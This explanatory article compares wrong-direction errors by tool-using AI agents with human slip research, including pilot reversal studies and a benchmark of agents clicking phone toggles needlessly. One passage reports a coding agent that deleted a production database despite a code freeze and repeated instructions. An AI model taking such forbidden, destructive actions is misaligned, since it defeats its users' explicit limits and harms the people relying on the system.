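# Wrong-direction actions by tool-using AI agents and lessons from human slip research

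## What counts as a wrong-direction action, and how psychologists classify slips

A wrong-direction action leaves its target in the opposite state to the one intended. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to software tools, can make this error when it sends payments, edits files or changes settings. For example, a user might ask an agent to request $30 from a friend, Daniel, and the agent might send Daniel $30 instead. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces its work on agent errors with this case, which is an illustration rather than a logged incident. The user would have been $30 better off if Daniel had paid the request, but is now $30 worse off. This $60 difference shows why the error deserves its own name. People make such errors too, and psychologists had terms for them decades before language models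 could send payments.

An agent works in a loop, and the error can enter at any point in it. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language. The model processes this along with the rest of its context (the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, results of earlier steps) and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. In the $30 case the function is "money_transfer". A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result. The model then makes another call, asks the user a question or reports that the task is done. Examples of harnesses include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) groups the causes of file damage by whether they lie with the model, the harness or the user. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call the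 harness "scaffolding" and point out that it can cause failures, as when a coding agent leaves a bug in place because not all the error messages in the terminal reach it.

The direction of an action usually depends on one small part of the call. This may be the function's name, as with "money_transfer", or a single argument, such as a field that takes either "buy" or "sell". The rest of the call can be correct, including the person (Daniel) and the sum ($30). Sometimes the instruction itself leaves the direction open. She and her colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying or refusing it.

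### Three forms, and some near neighbours

The definition depends on the end state alone, and an action can reach the wrong end state in three ways.

The agent may carry out the inverse of the change the user asked for. Many tools come in inverse pairs, two actions that cancel each other, such as grant and revoke or buy and sell. If a user holds 100 shares and orders 10 more, the intended holding is 110. An agent that sells 10 leaves 90, and the result is off by 20, twice the size of the order. An agent that did nothing would have been off by only 10. With an on/off state the damage can be smaller, since revoking access from someone who never had it changes nothing and leaves the same gap as plain inaction. (Request and send are an inverse pair only loosely, because a request moves no money until the other person pays.)

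An agent can also undo a state that is already what the user wants. For example, a user says "make sure the backup is on" when it is already on, and the agent switches it off when it should have done nothing. This is a reversal error, and it happens most easily with a toggle, a control that flips the current state.

In the remaining form of wrong-direction action, the agent does what the user has forbidden. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public records of agent failures, has an entry for July 2025 in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a production database. A code freeze was in force, and users had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. This differs from a reversal error, in which the agent defeats an instruction about a state, because the instruction here prohibited the act itself.

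In many agent failures, the action has the right direction but the wrong target, amount or scope. An agent can send the correct request to the wrong Daniel, ask for $300 instead of $30, or delete a whole folder when the user named one file. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of 199 incidents, codes the first two as "wrong target", which covers a wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. It codes agents that left their scope as "goal overreach" and lists "instruction disregard" as another cause. None of its nine causes is a wrong direction, so a sale instead of a purchase would have to be coded under one of those nine.

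An action can have both the wrong object and the wrong direction. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason retells a story from the *Spectator* of 1711 about Will Honeycombe, who picks up an odd pebble on a walk, takes out his watch to tell a friend the time, and a little later throws the watch into the Thames and puts the pebble in his watch pocket. Reason explains this as a swap of objects, in which throwing and pocketing were both sound actions but each was applied to the wrong thing. For the watch, the outcome was also in the wrong direction, because Honeycombe threw away what he meant to keep. Similarly, if a user wants two files treated in opposite ways, such as deleting the draft and keeping the final version, an agent that confuses them makes two wrong-direction actions from one mistake. If the agent deletes a file the user never mentioned, the error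 is one of wrong object.

The confusion may also occur in a call that only reads data. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to add up the payment requests a user had received, but called the function for requests the user had sent. It also fetched only the first page of results, and got $341 instead of the correct $833. No money moved, so this falls outside the definition. But the account held $391, which would have covered only the incorrect total, so a decision to pay based on it could have been wrong.

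### Norman's theory of slips

An end state shows that something went wrong, but not why. The fullest early scheme for classifying the causes is in Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981). Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents. He had collected about 200 himself and took the rest from Reason's published work, studies of pilot error and official accident reports. He defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend to perform.

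Norman explains action in three steps. It starts with an intention, such as driving home. The intention then activates a set of schemas, which are organised units of knowledge that can control behaviour, such as one for braking and one for keeping to the route. Many schemas are active at any moment, including some that belong to other tasks. Finally, an active schema takes effect when the situation matches its trigger conditions. The more active a schema is, the less exact the match has to be, so a weakly active schema may fail to take effect even when the match is good. A skilled person has to specify only the intention, and the rest runs largely by itself except at critical choice points. Norman's example is a driver who means to stop at the fish store. The route is almost the same as the route home, and the driver has to keep the deviation active until the turning. If it is too weak at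 that point, the driver goes home without stopping at the store.

Each step can fail, and this gives Norman his three classes of slips.

In the first class of slips, the intention itself is faulty. A mode error is an action that would suit the situation the person believes they are in, but not the actual one. Norman took the name from text editors that had one mode for typing and another for commands. In one experimental editor, a writer who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the means of undoing the deletion. This was also a wrong-direction action, because the writer meant to add text and removed it instead. A description error happens when an intention is too vague to distinguish between similar actions or objects. One of Norman's informants tossed a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket,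 which had a similar shape but was in another room.

The second class covers faulty activation. In a capture error, a more frequent or better-learned action replaces the intended one. For example, a person who had recently played cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King". Reason calls these errors strong habit intrusions and estimates that they make up about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips. He attributes a 1982 crash in Wales to one of them. A bus driver took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker, and six people died. In a loss of activation, the intention fades before it should control the action, as when a person stands in front of an open refrigerator wondering why. Norman places misordered steps under the same heading. He told a jogging companion that he had taken his degree at Harvard and then held posts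 at Penn, when the reverse was true.

Faulty triggering, the third class, means the right schema fires at the wrong moment or never fires. For example, a runner who was counting steps decided to greet a woman ahead, but when the woman said "Good morning", the runner answered "Thirty-three".

Norman writes that most slips have several causes, so a slip may fit more than one category in this scheme. He gives no percentages because observers choose what they record. He also explains why people can fail to notice their own slips, using the example of a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but asked for the window to be adjusted, and kept repeating the request through several rounds of confusion. On Norman's reading, the driver was monitoring pronunciation, and the wrong word was pronounced correctly. To catch a slip, a check has to compare intention and action at the same level.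 Similarly, a software harness that only verifies that an order has valid fields will pass a valid order to sell when the user asked to buy.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason separates slips from other errors by asking whether the person meant to act and, if so, whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip when execution failed or a lapse when memory failed. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjustment.

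By this test, an agent that sells because it confused two similar tools has slipped, while one that sells because it misread the instruction has made a mistake. The distinction is less clear than that, even for people. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) classed an error as a mistake if it arose before or while the intention was formed, and as a slip if it arose afterwards. By that rule, misjudging the situation is a mistake. Yet the same report has a table that lists mode errors, which are misjudged situations, as slips, and the 1981 article still classes them that way.

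The table below sets Norman's types beside possible analogies in an agent. Only one of these, swapped arguments, has a logged run behind it. *MENTOR* (2025), a study of tool use in small models, reproduces a run in which a model had already obtained the correct value of 1.0, then called the subtraction tool again with the two numbers in the wrong order and got −1.0.

| Type of slip | In a person | Possible counterpart in an agent |
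|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The action suits a situation that no longer holds | The context holds an old reading that the backup is off; the agent flips the switch and turns the backup off |
| Description error | The intention fits several similar actions or objects | Two tools have near-identical descriptions, and the model calls the opposite one |
| Capture error | A better-learned action takes over | The model grants access, the more common request, when the task was to revoke it |
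| Loss of activation | The intention fades before it is needed | "Do not delete" stands early in a long session and has no effect on a later call |
| Misordered components (under loss of activation in Norman's scheme) | Parts of a sequence change places | Sender and recipient change places in a transfer |
| Faulty triggering | An action meant for later, or only for thought, happens now | The agent carries out deletions that the user wanted to see as a list first |

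### Whether the terms fit a language model

The analogy with human slips is weakest for capture errors. In people, a habit takes over because practice has made it strong and attention is elsewhere. A language model has no motor habits, but some function names and phrasings were far more common than others in its training text. Reason's general rule of human error is that when a mental process is under-specified, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This rule might seem to cover both cases, since a model that drifted towards the usual tool would show the same pattern. However, the pattern would not establish a common cause, and the remedies could differ. Reason lists three conditions that promote slips: routine work in familiar surroundings, preoccupation or distraction, and a change of plan. Only the change of plan has an obvious equivalent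 in a prompt.

A second difficulty is finding reliable evidence of what an agent intended. For the slips he collected himself, Norman tried to record what the person had been thinking at the time. The nearest equivalent in an agent is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

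An experiment by Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, shows that a model can favour a worse move while still answering questions about its situation correctly. They placed an open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a nine-by-nine text maze where they could compute the best move at every step. At intermediate points in the model's reasoning, they forced it to name a move, and in separate queries they asked it about the state of the maze. The favoured move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six of the model's answers about the current state remained correct. In three other cases, offered only as illustrations, the model answered correctly that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway, which would be called a slip in a person.

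The written reasoning was a poor guide to when the model settled on a move. The favoured move typically became stable about halfway through the text, and nearly always before the model stated a choice. The reasoning still influenced the action. When the researchers pasted in reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. Okcu and colleagues use "belief" as an operational term for what they measured. These results come from one model in one small maze.

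Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found a similar split in four small open models. They counted a question as needing a tool if the model, working without one, failed it at least once in ten attempts. On arithmetic, the models' decisions about whether to call a tool disagreed with this standard in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to detect whether a question needed a tool. In most disagreements in the two models they traced case by case, the classifier was right but the model did not act accordingly. When they forced one model, Qwen3-8B, to obey the classifier, its disagreements on arithmetic fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent, so its activations contained usable information about whether it needed a tool. The study examined the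 decision whether to call a tool, which is quite different from calling the opposite tool.

The gap may also depend heavily on the kind of model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often a model judges correctly but acts wrongly with how often it does the reverse. On tasks that always required an external tool, the difference was 42.6 points for one large Qwen model and 2.0 points for the variant that reasons before answering. If that holds more widely, much of what looks like slipping in agents occurs in models that act without reasoning first.

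Even when an agent writes down its reasoning, it can be hard to tell a slip from a mistake. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines a poker-playing agent that writes down its estimates and the betting rule before each move. In 218 decisions the agent misapplied the rule it had just stated, and in 99.5 per cent of these the rule implied a raise but the agent called, checked or folded. The study classes this failure as an invalid inference, which in Reason's terms is closer to a mistake than a slip. In one example, after stating the rule, the agent talked itself out of the raise with a remark about "marginal strength". Someone who saw only the rule and the move would diagnose a slip, in which the plan is right and the action is wrong.

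An outside observer of the $30 payment has even less evidence of what went wrong. The model may have missed the word "request", taken it to mean that Daniel was asking for money, or processed the instruction correctly and then produced the wrong function name. All three errors would produce the same tool call. Some researchers therefore classify failures by what they can observe. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures by where they appear in the record of a run (in the reasoning, the control flow or the action), whereas Norman sorted slips by what he called their presumed sources.

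Ezell and colleagues take a middle course that seems the most defensible. Like human-factors researchers, they trace an error to the function that failed, whether observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. But they treat these cognitive errors as an analytic category for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour, which suggest hypotheses about causes and don't imply a human-like mental state. To explain the errors, they look for faults in the system, such as its training or scaffolding, and in the context, such as a vague request or a broken tool. Under this approach, calling a failure a "capture error" is a hypothesis about where to look for its cause, and it can be wrong.

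Testing such a proposal requires records. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the prompts, the reasoning text, the tool calls and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The instruction and the tool's state before and after the action are enough to show whether the action went in the wrong direction. To find out why, an investigator would have to rerun the same model version with one change, such as renaming the payment tool, and see whether the money still goes to Daniel.

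## How often people act in the wrong direction

Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind on people since the 1940s. They change a control or display, keep the task the same, and count how often someone acts in the wrong direction. Engineers use expert estimates of error rates for tasks that nobody has tested. Both the experiments and the estimates suggest that expectation and design matter a great deal, but they differ on how much.

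### Estimates for nuclear control rooms

Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, contains a widely used set of human error probabilities. Each is the estimated chance that a person makes a given error on one occasion. Analysts use these probabilities to work out how human errors could disable a plant's safety equipment. The October 1980 draft has three estimates for turning a control in the wrong direction.

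| Condition | Estimated probability | Uncertainty bounds |
|---|---|---|
| The control works the way people expect | 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| The control violates a strong expectation, in normal operation | 0.05 (1 in 20) | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| The control violates a strong expectation, under high stress | 0.5 (1 in 2) | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Swain and Guttmann call such an expectation a "populational stereotype", meaning the direction in which most people in a population will move a control, without instructions, to get a certain result. For example, most people turn a knob clockwise when they want more of something. If a knob has to be turned anticlockwise for more, its users have to override that habit every time.

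The estimates cover only the first wrong movement. They do not account for an operator who notices an unexpected reading and turns the control back, and the handbook treats checks by a colleague separately.

The effect of design is more certain than the effect of stress. The ranges for the expected and unexpected designs do not overlap. The unexpected design makes wrong turns ten times as likely even at the closest ends of the ranges (0.001 and 0.01), and a hundred times as likely at the central values. For stress, the ranges meet at 0.1, where normal operation ends and high stress begins.

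The same table gives a 0.003 chance of selecting the wrong control from a group of controls that differ only in their labels, six times the estimate for turning a conventional control the wrong way. But if a control violates a strong expectation about which way it turns, people are about 17 times as likely to turn it the wrong way as to select the wrong control from such a group. An engineer with a limited budget would therefore fix the unconventional control before the confusing labels.

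These figures are informed judgements about nuclear plant operators. The final edition dates from August 1983, according to Minogue's *Research Information Letter No. 140*, a memo from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That edition's abstract still describes the probabilities as "estimated". The NRC has since searched the literature for data on human error to support a newer method, IDHEAS-G.

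### What people expect a control to do

Researchers can measure how strong a stereotype is. In *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, Fitts (1949) describes an experiment in which M. J. Warrick asked people to centre a light on a straight display by turning a knob. The light moved towards the centre whichever way they turned it, so any preference for one direction came from the people themselves. In one arrangement of knob and display, 84 per cent consistently turned the knob clockwise, 2 per cent turned it anticlockwise, and 14 per cent were inconsistent. In another, the figures were 32, 24 and 44 per cent.

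In the first arrangement, a designer who makes anticlockwise the correct direction will mislead most users. The second arrangement has no strong stereotype, so some users will go wrong whichever direction the designer picks. Warrick found that people often responded inconsistently when the knob and the display were on panels at right angles. A better layout can therefore give users an expectation about direction, which the designer can then match.

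Fitts also gives error counts from an experiment by Mitchell, in which people used a lever to move a marker upwards. Ten people tried each arrangement. When the lever had to go up, they made an average of 3.0 errors in 60 trials, and when it had to go down they made 8.0. With a second activity to carry on at the same time, the averages rose to 4.2 and 11.9. The awkward direction thus multiplied errors by 2.7 in the simple task and by 2.8 in the double one. (Some of these may have been errors of another kind, so the counts are only an approximate measure of wrong-direction actions.)

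Taylor (1969) describes a 1944 study by Vince that found a similar effect. People moved a lever to make a pointer follow a track, and they made larger errors when they had to raise the lever to lower the pointer.

A conventional control can become error-prone when the control next to it is unconventional. Warrick had people adjust two knobs alternately, each with its own semicircular display. They did best when turning either knob clockwise moved its display clockwise, less well when both displays moved the opposite way, and worst when one knob followed the stereotype and the other violated it. In the mixed arrangement, they made more errors on the knob that followed the stereotype. Fitts suggests that they were concentrating on the unfamiliar rule and carried it over to the familiar knob.

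### Reversals that pilots remembered

Two years before that review, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones asked pilots to describe errors they had made or seen others make. Their report on instruments, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), analyses 270 accounts. Fitts, Jones and their colleagues interviewed 50 pilots individually and another 50 in groups, and received 524 written forms, 187 of which described an error with an instrument. They kept the accounts anonymous and accepted only detailed ones from the pilot who made the error or an eyewitness.

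In 47 of the 270 accounts, or 17 per cent, a pilot had read an instrument in the wrong direction, so that the correction made the problem worse. Fitts and Jones used "reversal error" for any misread direction, but elsewhere in this text the term means undoing a state that was already right. The only larger category, with 48 accounts, covered altimeters and other instruments on which pilots had to combine two pointers, or a pointer and a number in a window.

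Of the 47 reversals, 22 involved the aircraft's bank or pitch, 19 its heading and 6 other instruments. One instructor described a student who was practising take-offs by instruments alone. When the aircraft began to drift left, the student misread the heading and tried to correct the drift with the left rudder instead of the right. As the drift grew worse, the student pressed harder, until the aircraft left the runway, bounced over a fence and took off at 45 degrees to its proper course.

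The 17 per cent is a share of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many times these pilots read their instruments correctly. Memory may also have distorted the share in either direction. Pilots are likely to remember crashing through a fence, but may never notice rolling the wrong way for half a second. Fewer of Fitts and Jones's forms described instrument errors than control errors, and they thought that pilots might make fewer instrument errors, or might fail to notice or recall them.

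The accounts include instrument errors by experienced pilots as well as beginners. Of the 270 errors, first pilots made 125 and cadets made 48. Without flying hours for each group, these counts cannot show which group erred more often.

Fitts and Jones also collected 460 errors in using aircraft controls. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) says these included using the wrong control, adjusting a control badly and forgetting to use it. Using the wrong control had already caused crashes in the Second World War. On the B-17 bomber, the levers for the landing gear and the wing flaps were side by side and almost identical, and pilots who had just landed often retracted the gear instead of the flaps. This was also a wrong-direction action on the landing gear, which should have stayed down, and it resembles what happened to Honeycombe's watch. Pilots of the C-47,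 whose levers were further apart and worked differently, did not make the error.

Both reports led Fitts and Jones to blame the cockpit more than the pilot. They thought inconsistency between instruments was probably the most important design factor in reversals. Their example was a pilot who descends too fast on a landing approach and drifts to the right. The needles for altitude and rate of climb turn anticlockwise while the glide path needle goes up. The rate-of-turn needle goes right while the needle for the runway's direction goes left. All the readings are correct, but the pilot has to apply a different rule to each.

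*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), a follow-up, suggests that the work on controls also applies outside aviation. It compares errors by pilots, drivers and computer users, and concludes that the categories for control errors fit driving and computer use better than the categories for instrument-reading errors do. Drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

### Why pilots roll the wrong way

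The attitude indicator, the instrument behind many of the 1947 reversals, is still in use. It has a small aircraft symbol and a line that represents the horizon. In the conventional design, the symbol stays fixed and the line tilts, as the real horizon appears to do from the window of a banking aircraft. When the aircraft banks left, the line rotates clockwise. A pilot who mistakes the line for the aircraft will see a bank to the right and roll left to correct it, which makes the real bank steeper. Researchers call this a roll reversal error.

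The design copies the view outside, which seems sensible, but Fitts explains that people see movement against whatever they take to be the background. In clear weather, the earth is the background and the aircraft moves against it. In cloud, the pilot can see only the cockpit, so the cockpit becomes the background and the small horizon line appears to move. People also tend to assume that they control the moving part of a display. In two early experiments, one in Britain and one in the United States, novices made fewer errors with an indicator whose moving part they could treat as the aircraft.

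This ambiguity causes errors even when nothing else misleads the pilot. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier experiments in which pilots had to level the wings from a bank they did not know in advance. The pilots rolled the wrong way in 4.5 to 8.7 per cent of cases.

A false expectation makes the error far more common. In *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2020) tested 20 people with no pilot training in a simulator that did not move. The participants flew a turn by looking outside. The outside view was then replaced by the attitude indicator, which they had to use to level the wings. The indicator usually showed the turn they had just been flying, but sometimes it showed a bank in the opposite direction. They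 rolled the wrong way in 75 per cent of those cases, 11.2 times the rate of 6.7 per cent when they had flown no turn beforehand.

In other runs the indicator showed level flight, so the right response was to do nothing. The participants still rolled the aircraft in 30 per cent of these runs, which means that some were acting on their expectation and ignoring the display. But the error rate was 2.5 times higher when the display showed an opposite bank, so in many cases they seem to have looked at the display and misread it.

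In real flight, a pilot's sense of balance can create the same false expectation. The inner ear does not detect a very slow roll. If an aircraft banks slowly to the left and then rolls part of the way back fast enough to notice, the pilot feels only the second movement and may believe that the aircraft is banking right. Pilots call this illusion "the leans". Investigators have linked confusion about bank to several fatal accidents, including the crash of a Kenya Airways Boeing 737 in 2007.

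van den Hoed and colleagues reproduced the illusion with 18 airline pilots in a moving simulator. While a pilot worked on a distracting task, the cabin tilted by 3.5 degrees over a minute, too slowly to feel. The attitude indicator then went dark for 33 seconds. An alarm announced that the autopilot had disconnected, the cabin tilted back to level quickly enough for the pilot to feel it, and a second later the indicator reappeared. It showed a 30-degree bank in the direction opposite to the movement the pilot had just felt. In most of the other runs the movement and the indicator agreed, so the pilots had reason to trust what they felt.

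The pilots rolled the wrong way in 14 of the 72 misleading runs (19.4 per cent) and 5 of the 72 runs without any movement (6.9 per cent). The difference was statistically significant, but with so few errors the ratio of 2.8 is uncertain. No pilot made an error when the cabin moved but the indicator showed level flight, so the pilots, unlike some of the non-pilots, were not simply acting on what they felt. They looked at the indicator, but the false expectation made them misread it.

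The more experienced pilots did no better in the misleading runs. Their group averaged about 17,000 flight hours and had an error rate of 20.0 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for the group averaging about 2,300 hours. The groups had only eight and ten pilots, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Pilots made fewer errors after recent exposure to the misleading movement. Seven of the 18 (38.9 per cent) erred the first time they met it, and none did the fourth time. The first figure is probably more relevant to a pilot who meets the illusion unprepared. Neither figure applies fully to real flights, because the researchers told the pilots to respond at once, which forced them to rely on intuition, and the pilots corrected all their errors quickly. On average they went 3.8 degrees further into the bank before they recovered.

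### Testing a redesigned display

To make the horizon line look more like a background and less like a moving object, Van Droogenbroeck, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Bank Angle Representation of the Attitude Indicator*, added three depth cues to the conventional display: lines on the ground that converge at the horizon, colours that fade towards it, and a shadow under the aircraft symbol. They asked 25 airline pilots to level the wings 96 times each, half of them with the new display. In half of the runs, the cabin first moved in a misleading direction. A computer fault spoiled the data for two pilots, leaving 23.

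The new display did not significantly reduce errors. The median error rate was 2.0 per cent with the depth cues and 2.1 per cent without them. The pilots also took slightly longer to respond with the new display, at 1.07 seconds compared with 1.04. Yet 56 per cent of them preferred it, while 36 per cent preferred the old one. A designer who had asked for the pilots' opinions but not measured their errors would have recommended the change.

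The test may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Twelve of the 23 pilots rolled the wrong way the first time the movement was misleading, but the median error rate over all the misleading runs was only 4.2 per cent, and six pilots made no errors at all. Since the movement was misleading half the time, the pilots had good reason to stop relying on it. In the first ten misleading runs, 31.3 per cent of the errors occurred with the new display and 68.7 per cent with the old. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, so it is only a reason to repeat the experiment with a harder task.

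The redesign also left the main ambiguity in place, because the horizon still moved and the aircraft symbol still did not. The researchers deliberately kept this. Pilots have spent thousands of hours with the conventional display, and a display that moved the other way could cause new reversals while they retrained.

### Whether the rate changes by orders of magnitude

In these experiments, an awkward control or a false expectation multiplied error rates by 2.7 to 11.2. Swain and Guttmann's estimates imply a factor of 100 for a badly designed control, and 1,000 if the operator is also under high stress. The experiments cannot test these larger factors because their starting error rates were too high. For example, the airline pilots rolled the wrong way in 6.9 per cent of runs without misleading movement, so even if they had erred in every misleading run, the rate would have been only about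 14 times as high.

To see a hundredfold increase, researchers would need to start with a control that people almost never turn the wrong way, and errors that rare are hard to count. At the handbook's rate of 1 in 2,000, a researcher would need about 20,000 trials to expect ten errors, and an experiment with 72 trials would probably record none. The lowest rates therefore come from expert judgement, while the highest, up to 75 per cent, come from measurement. The claim that design and expectation change the rate by orders of magnitude depends on comparing these two kinds of rate, which concern different people doing different tasks.

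The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI agents. An agent that acts in the wrong direction once in every 100 tool calls, on average, has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 calls without such an error.

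## Misreading the current state and switching it the wrong way

The airline pilots who rolled the wrong way made what Norman would call a mode error, because they corrected for the bank they thought they saw instead of the real one. An AI agent can make the same kind of error with an on/off switch on a phone's settings screen. When researchers tested agents on thousands of these switches, the agents often clicked when they should have left the switch alone, but misreading the switch explains only part of this.

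### How a toggle turns a misreading into a reversal

Suppose a user tells an agent to turn the Wi-Fi on, and the only control is a toggle. The agent has to read the current state from the screen, infer the desired state from the instruction, and click only if the two differ. The table shows what happens when the agent reads the current state correctly or misreads it, assuming it does everything else correctly.

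| | Agent reads the Wi-Fi as off and clicks | Agent reads the Wi-Fi as on and stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Wi-Fi is really off** | Wi-Fi ends on, as the user asked | Wi-Fi stays off, and the request fails |
| **Wi-Fi is really on** | Wi-Fi ends off: a reversal error | Wi-Fi stays on, as the user asked |

An agent that clicks whenever it receives a request about the Wi-Fi, without checking its current state, is always in the left-hand column. It succeeds every time the Wi-Fi starts in the wrong state, so the fault may go unnoticed until a user asks for the state the Wi-Fi is already in.

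Let *s* be the actual state, *b* the state the agent reads and *d* the desired state, each of them 0 for off or 1 for on. The agent clicks when *b* and *d* differ, so the final state is *s* ⊕ *b* ⊕ *d*, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If the agent reads the state correctly, *s* and *b* cancel and the result is *d*; otherwise the result is always the opposite of *d*. An agent that misreads both the switch and the instruction ends in the right state by luck, and a test based only on the end state would count this as a success. With an absolute command such as "set to on", the final state doesn't depend on *s* or *b*, so misreading the switch does no harm.

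An agent can be wrong about the current state even if it reads every screen correctly. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) distinguishes the agent's state from the environment's. The agent's state is a context window containing past observations, past actions and its own reasoning. The environment's state includes the actual windows, switches, permissions and network conditions. The agent observes the environment through screenshots and similar tools, so its version can be out of date whenever something changes between two screenshots.

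The delay can be as short as one step. According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), most agents that work through a screen choose each action from observations collected before or at the start of their current reasoning. They generally do not revise an unfinished decision if the screen changes while they are reasoning. If the user turns the Wi-Fi on during that time, the agent's click will turn it off again.

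### A benchmark built from 40,918 toggles

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, built a test of whether agents can leave a switch alone when it is already in the correct state. They took phone screenshots from six public datasets, used software to find the clickable items and marked each item with a red box. Two AI models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, independently judged whether each item was a toggle, what it controlled and whether it was on or off. The researchers kept only the items on which the two models agreed, which left 40,918 toggles, and then removed the red boxes.

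Each toggle supplied two cases with opposite instructions. For example, if a screenshot shows notifications switched on, one case asks the agent to turn them off, and the correct action is to click the toggle. The other asks the agent to turn them on, and the correct action is to declare the task complete. Of the 81,836 cases, half were already in the desired state. Wu and colleagues set aside 8,184 cases for testing and used the other 73,652 for training.

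The test uses still images, so no switch moves. Wu and colleagues compared the action each agent proposed, including the screen coordinates of any click, with the correct one. Such tests commonly accept a click that misses its target by up to 14 per cent of the screen, but the team lowered the limit to 4 per cent because toggles are small.

### Clicking and hitting the switch

The first two columns of figures below give error rates for the cases in which the toggle was already in the desired state. N-FPTR counts every case in which the agent clicked anywhere, while N-FPR counts only clicks on the toggle itself, which would have reversed it. The last column covers the other half of the benchmark, in which the agent did have to click, and gives the share of cases in which it hit the toggle. All figures are percentages and describe the models before any training by Wu and colleagues.

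| Model | Clicked needlessly (N-FPTR) | Would have reversed the toggle (N-FPR) | Hit the toggle when it had to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 20.7 | 6.3 | 53.9 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.7 | 11.1 | 60.0 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.2 | 14.7 | 49.0 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 40.4 | 12.6 | 49.3 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.3 | 17.6 | 54.9 |
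| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.1 | 28.7 | 52.1 |

The six open models, from Qwen-2-VL-72B downwards, clicked needlessly in 21 to 64 per cent of cases and would have reversed the toggle in 6 to 29 per cent. Only the second range measures wrong-direction actions, because a click that misses the toggle may land on empty space or another control, and the benchmark does not record which.

GPT-5 would have reversed only 3.0 per cent of the toggles, one of the lowest rates among the models, but mostly because its aim was poor. It clicked needlessly in 36.1 per cent of cases, and when a click was needed, it hit the toggle only 15.3 per cent of the time. If its needless clicks had landed on the toggle as often as those of OS-Atlas-7B (45 per cent of the time), it would have reversed about 16 per cent of the toggles. A model that gets better at finding controls on a screen, but no better at deciding whether to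 use them, will therefore make more reversal errors.

An agent that declared every task complete without clicking would score 50 per cent on the whole benchmark and never switch anything the wrong way. Five of the nine models scored lower, including GPT-5 with 37.1 per cent.

These rates apply only when the setting is already right, which is probably much rarer in real requests than in the benchmark. If the setting were already right in one request out of ten, OS-Atlas-7B would make about three reversals per 100 requests. A user who often makes requests like "make sure the backup is on" would see more reversals.

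### Why the agents clicked

Plain misreading can account for only about four percentage points of the needless clicks. Each screenshot appears with both instructions, so an agent that misreads a switch as off, and then compares correctly, will click it needlessly when the user wants it on and wrongly leave it alone when the user wants it off. Misreading alone should therefore produce the two errors about equally often, but the untrained models wrongly left a toggle alone in only 0.8 to 3.7 per cent of the cases that needed a click.

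The instruction itself may affect how the agent reads the current state. People mostly ask for a setting to be turned on when it is off, so "turn on" is evidence that the switch is off, even before the agent looks. The non-pilots in Landman and colleagues' simulator made a similar error when a turn they had just flown led them to misread the attitude indicator. The instruction may have had this effect in a run shown by Wu and colleagues, in which OS-Atlas-7B was asked to turn on the Wi-Fi on a simulated phone. The Wi-Fi was already on, but the agent read the switch as off and clicked it, then kept switching the Wi-Fi on and off in an endless loop.

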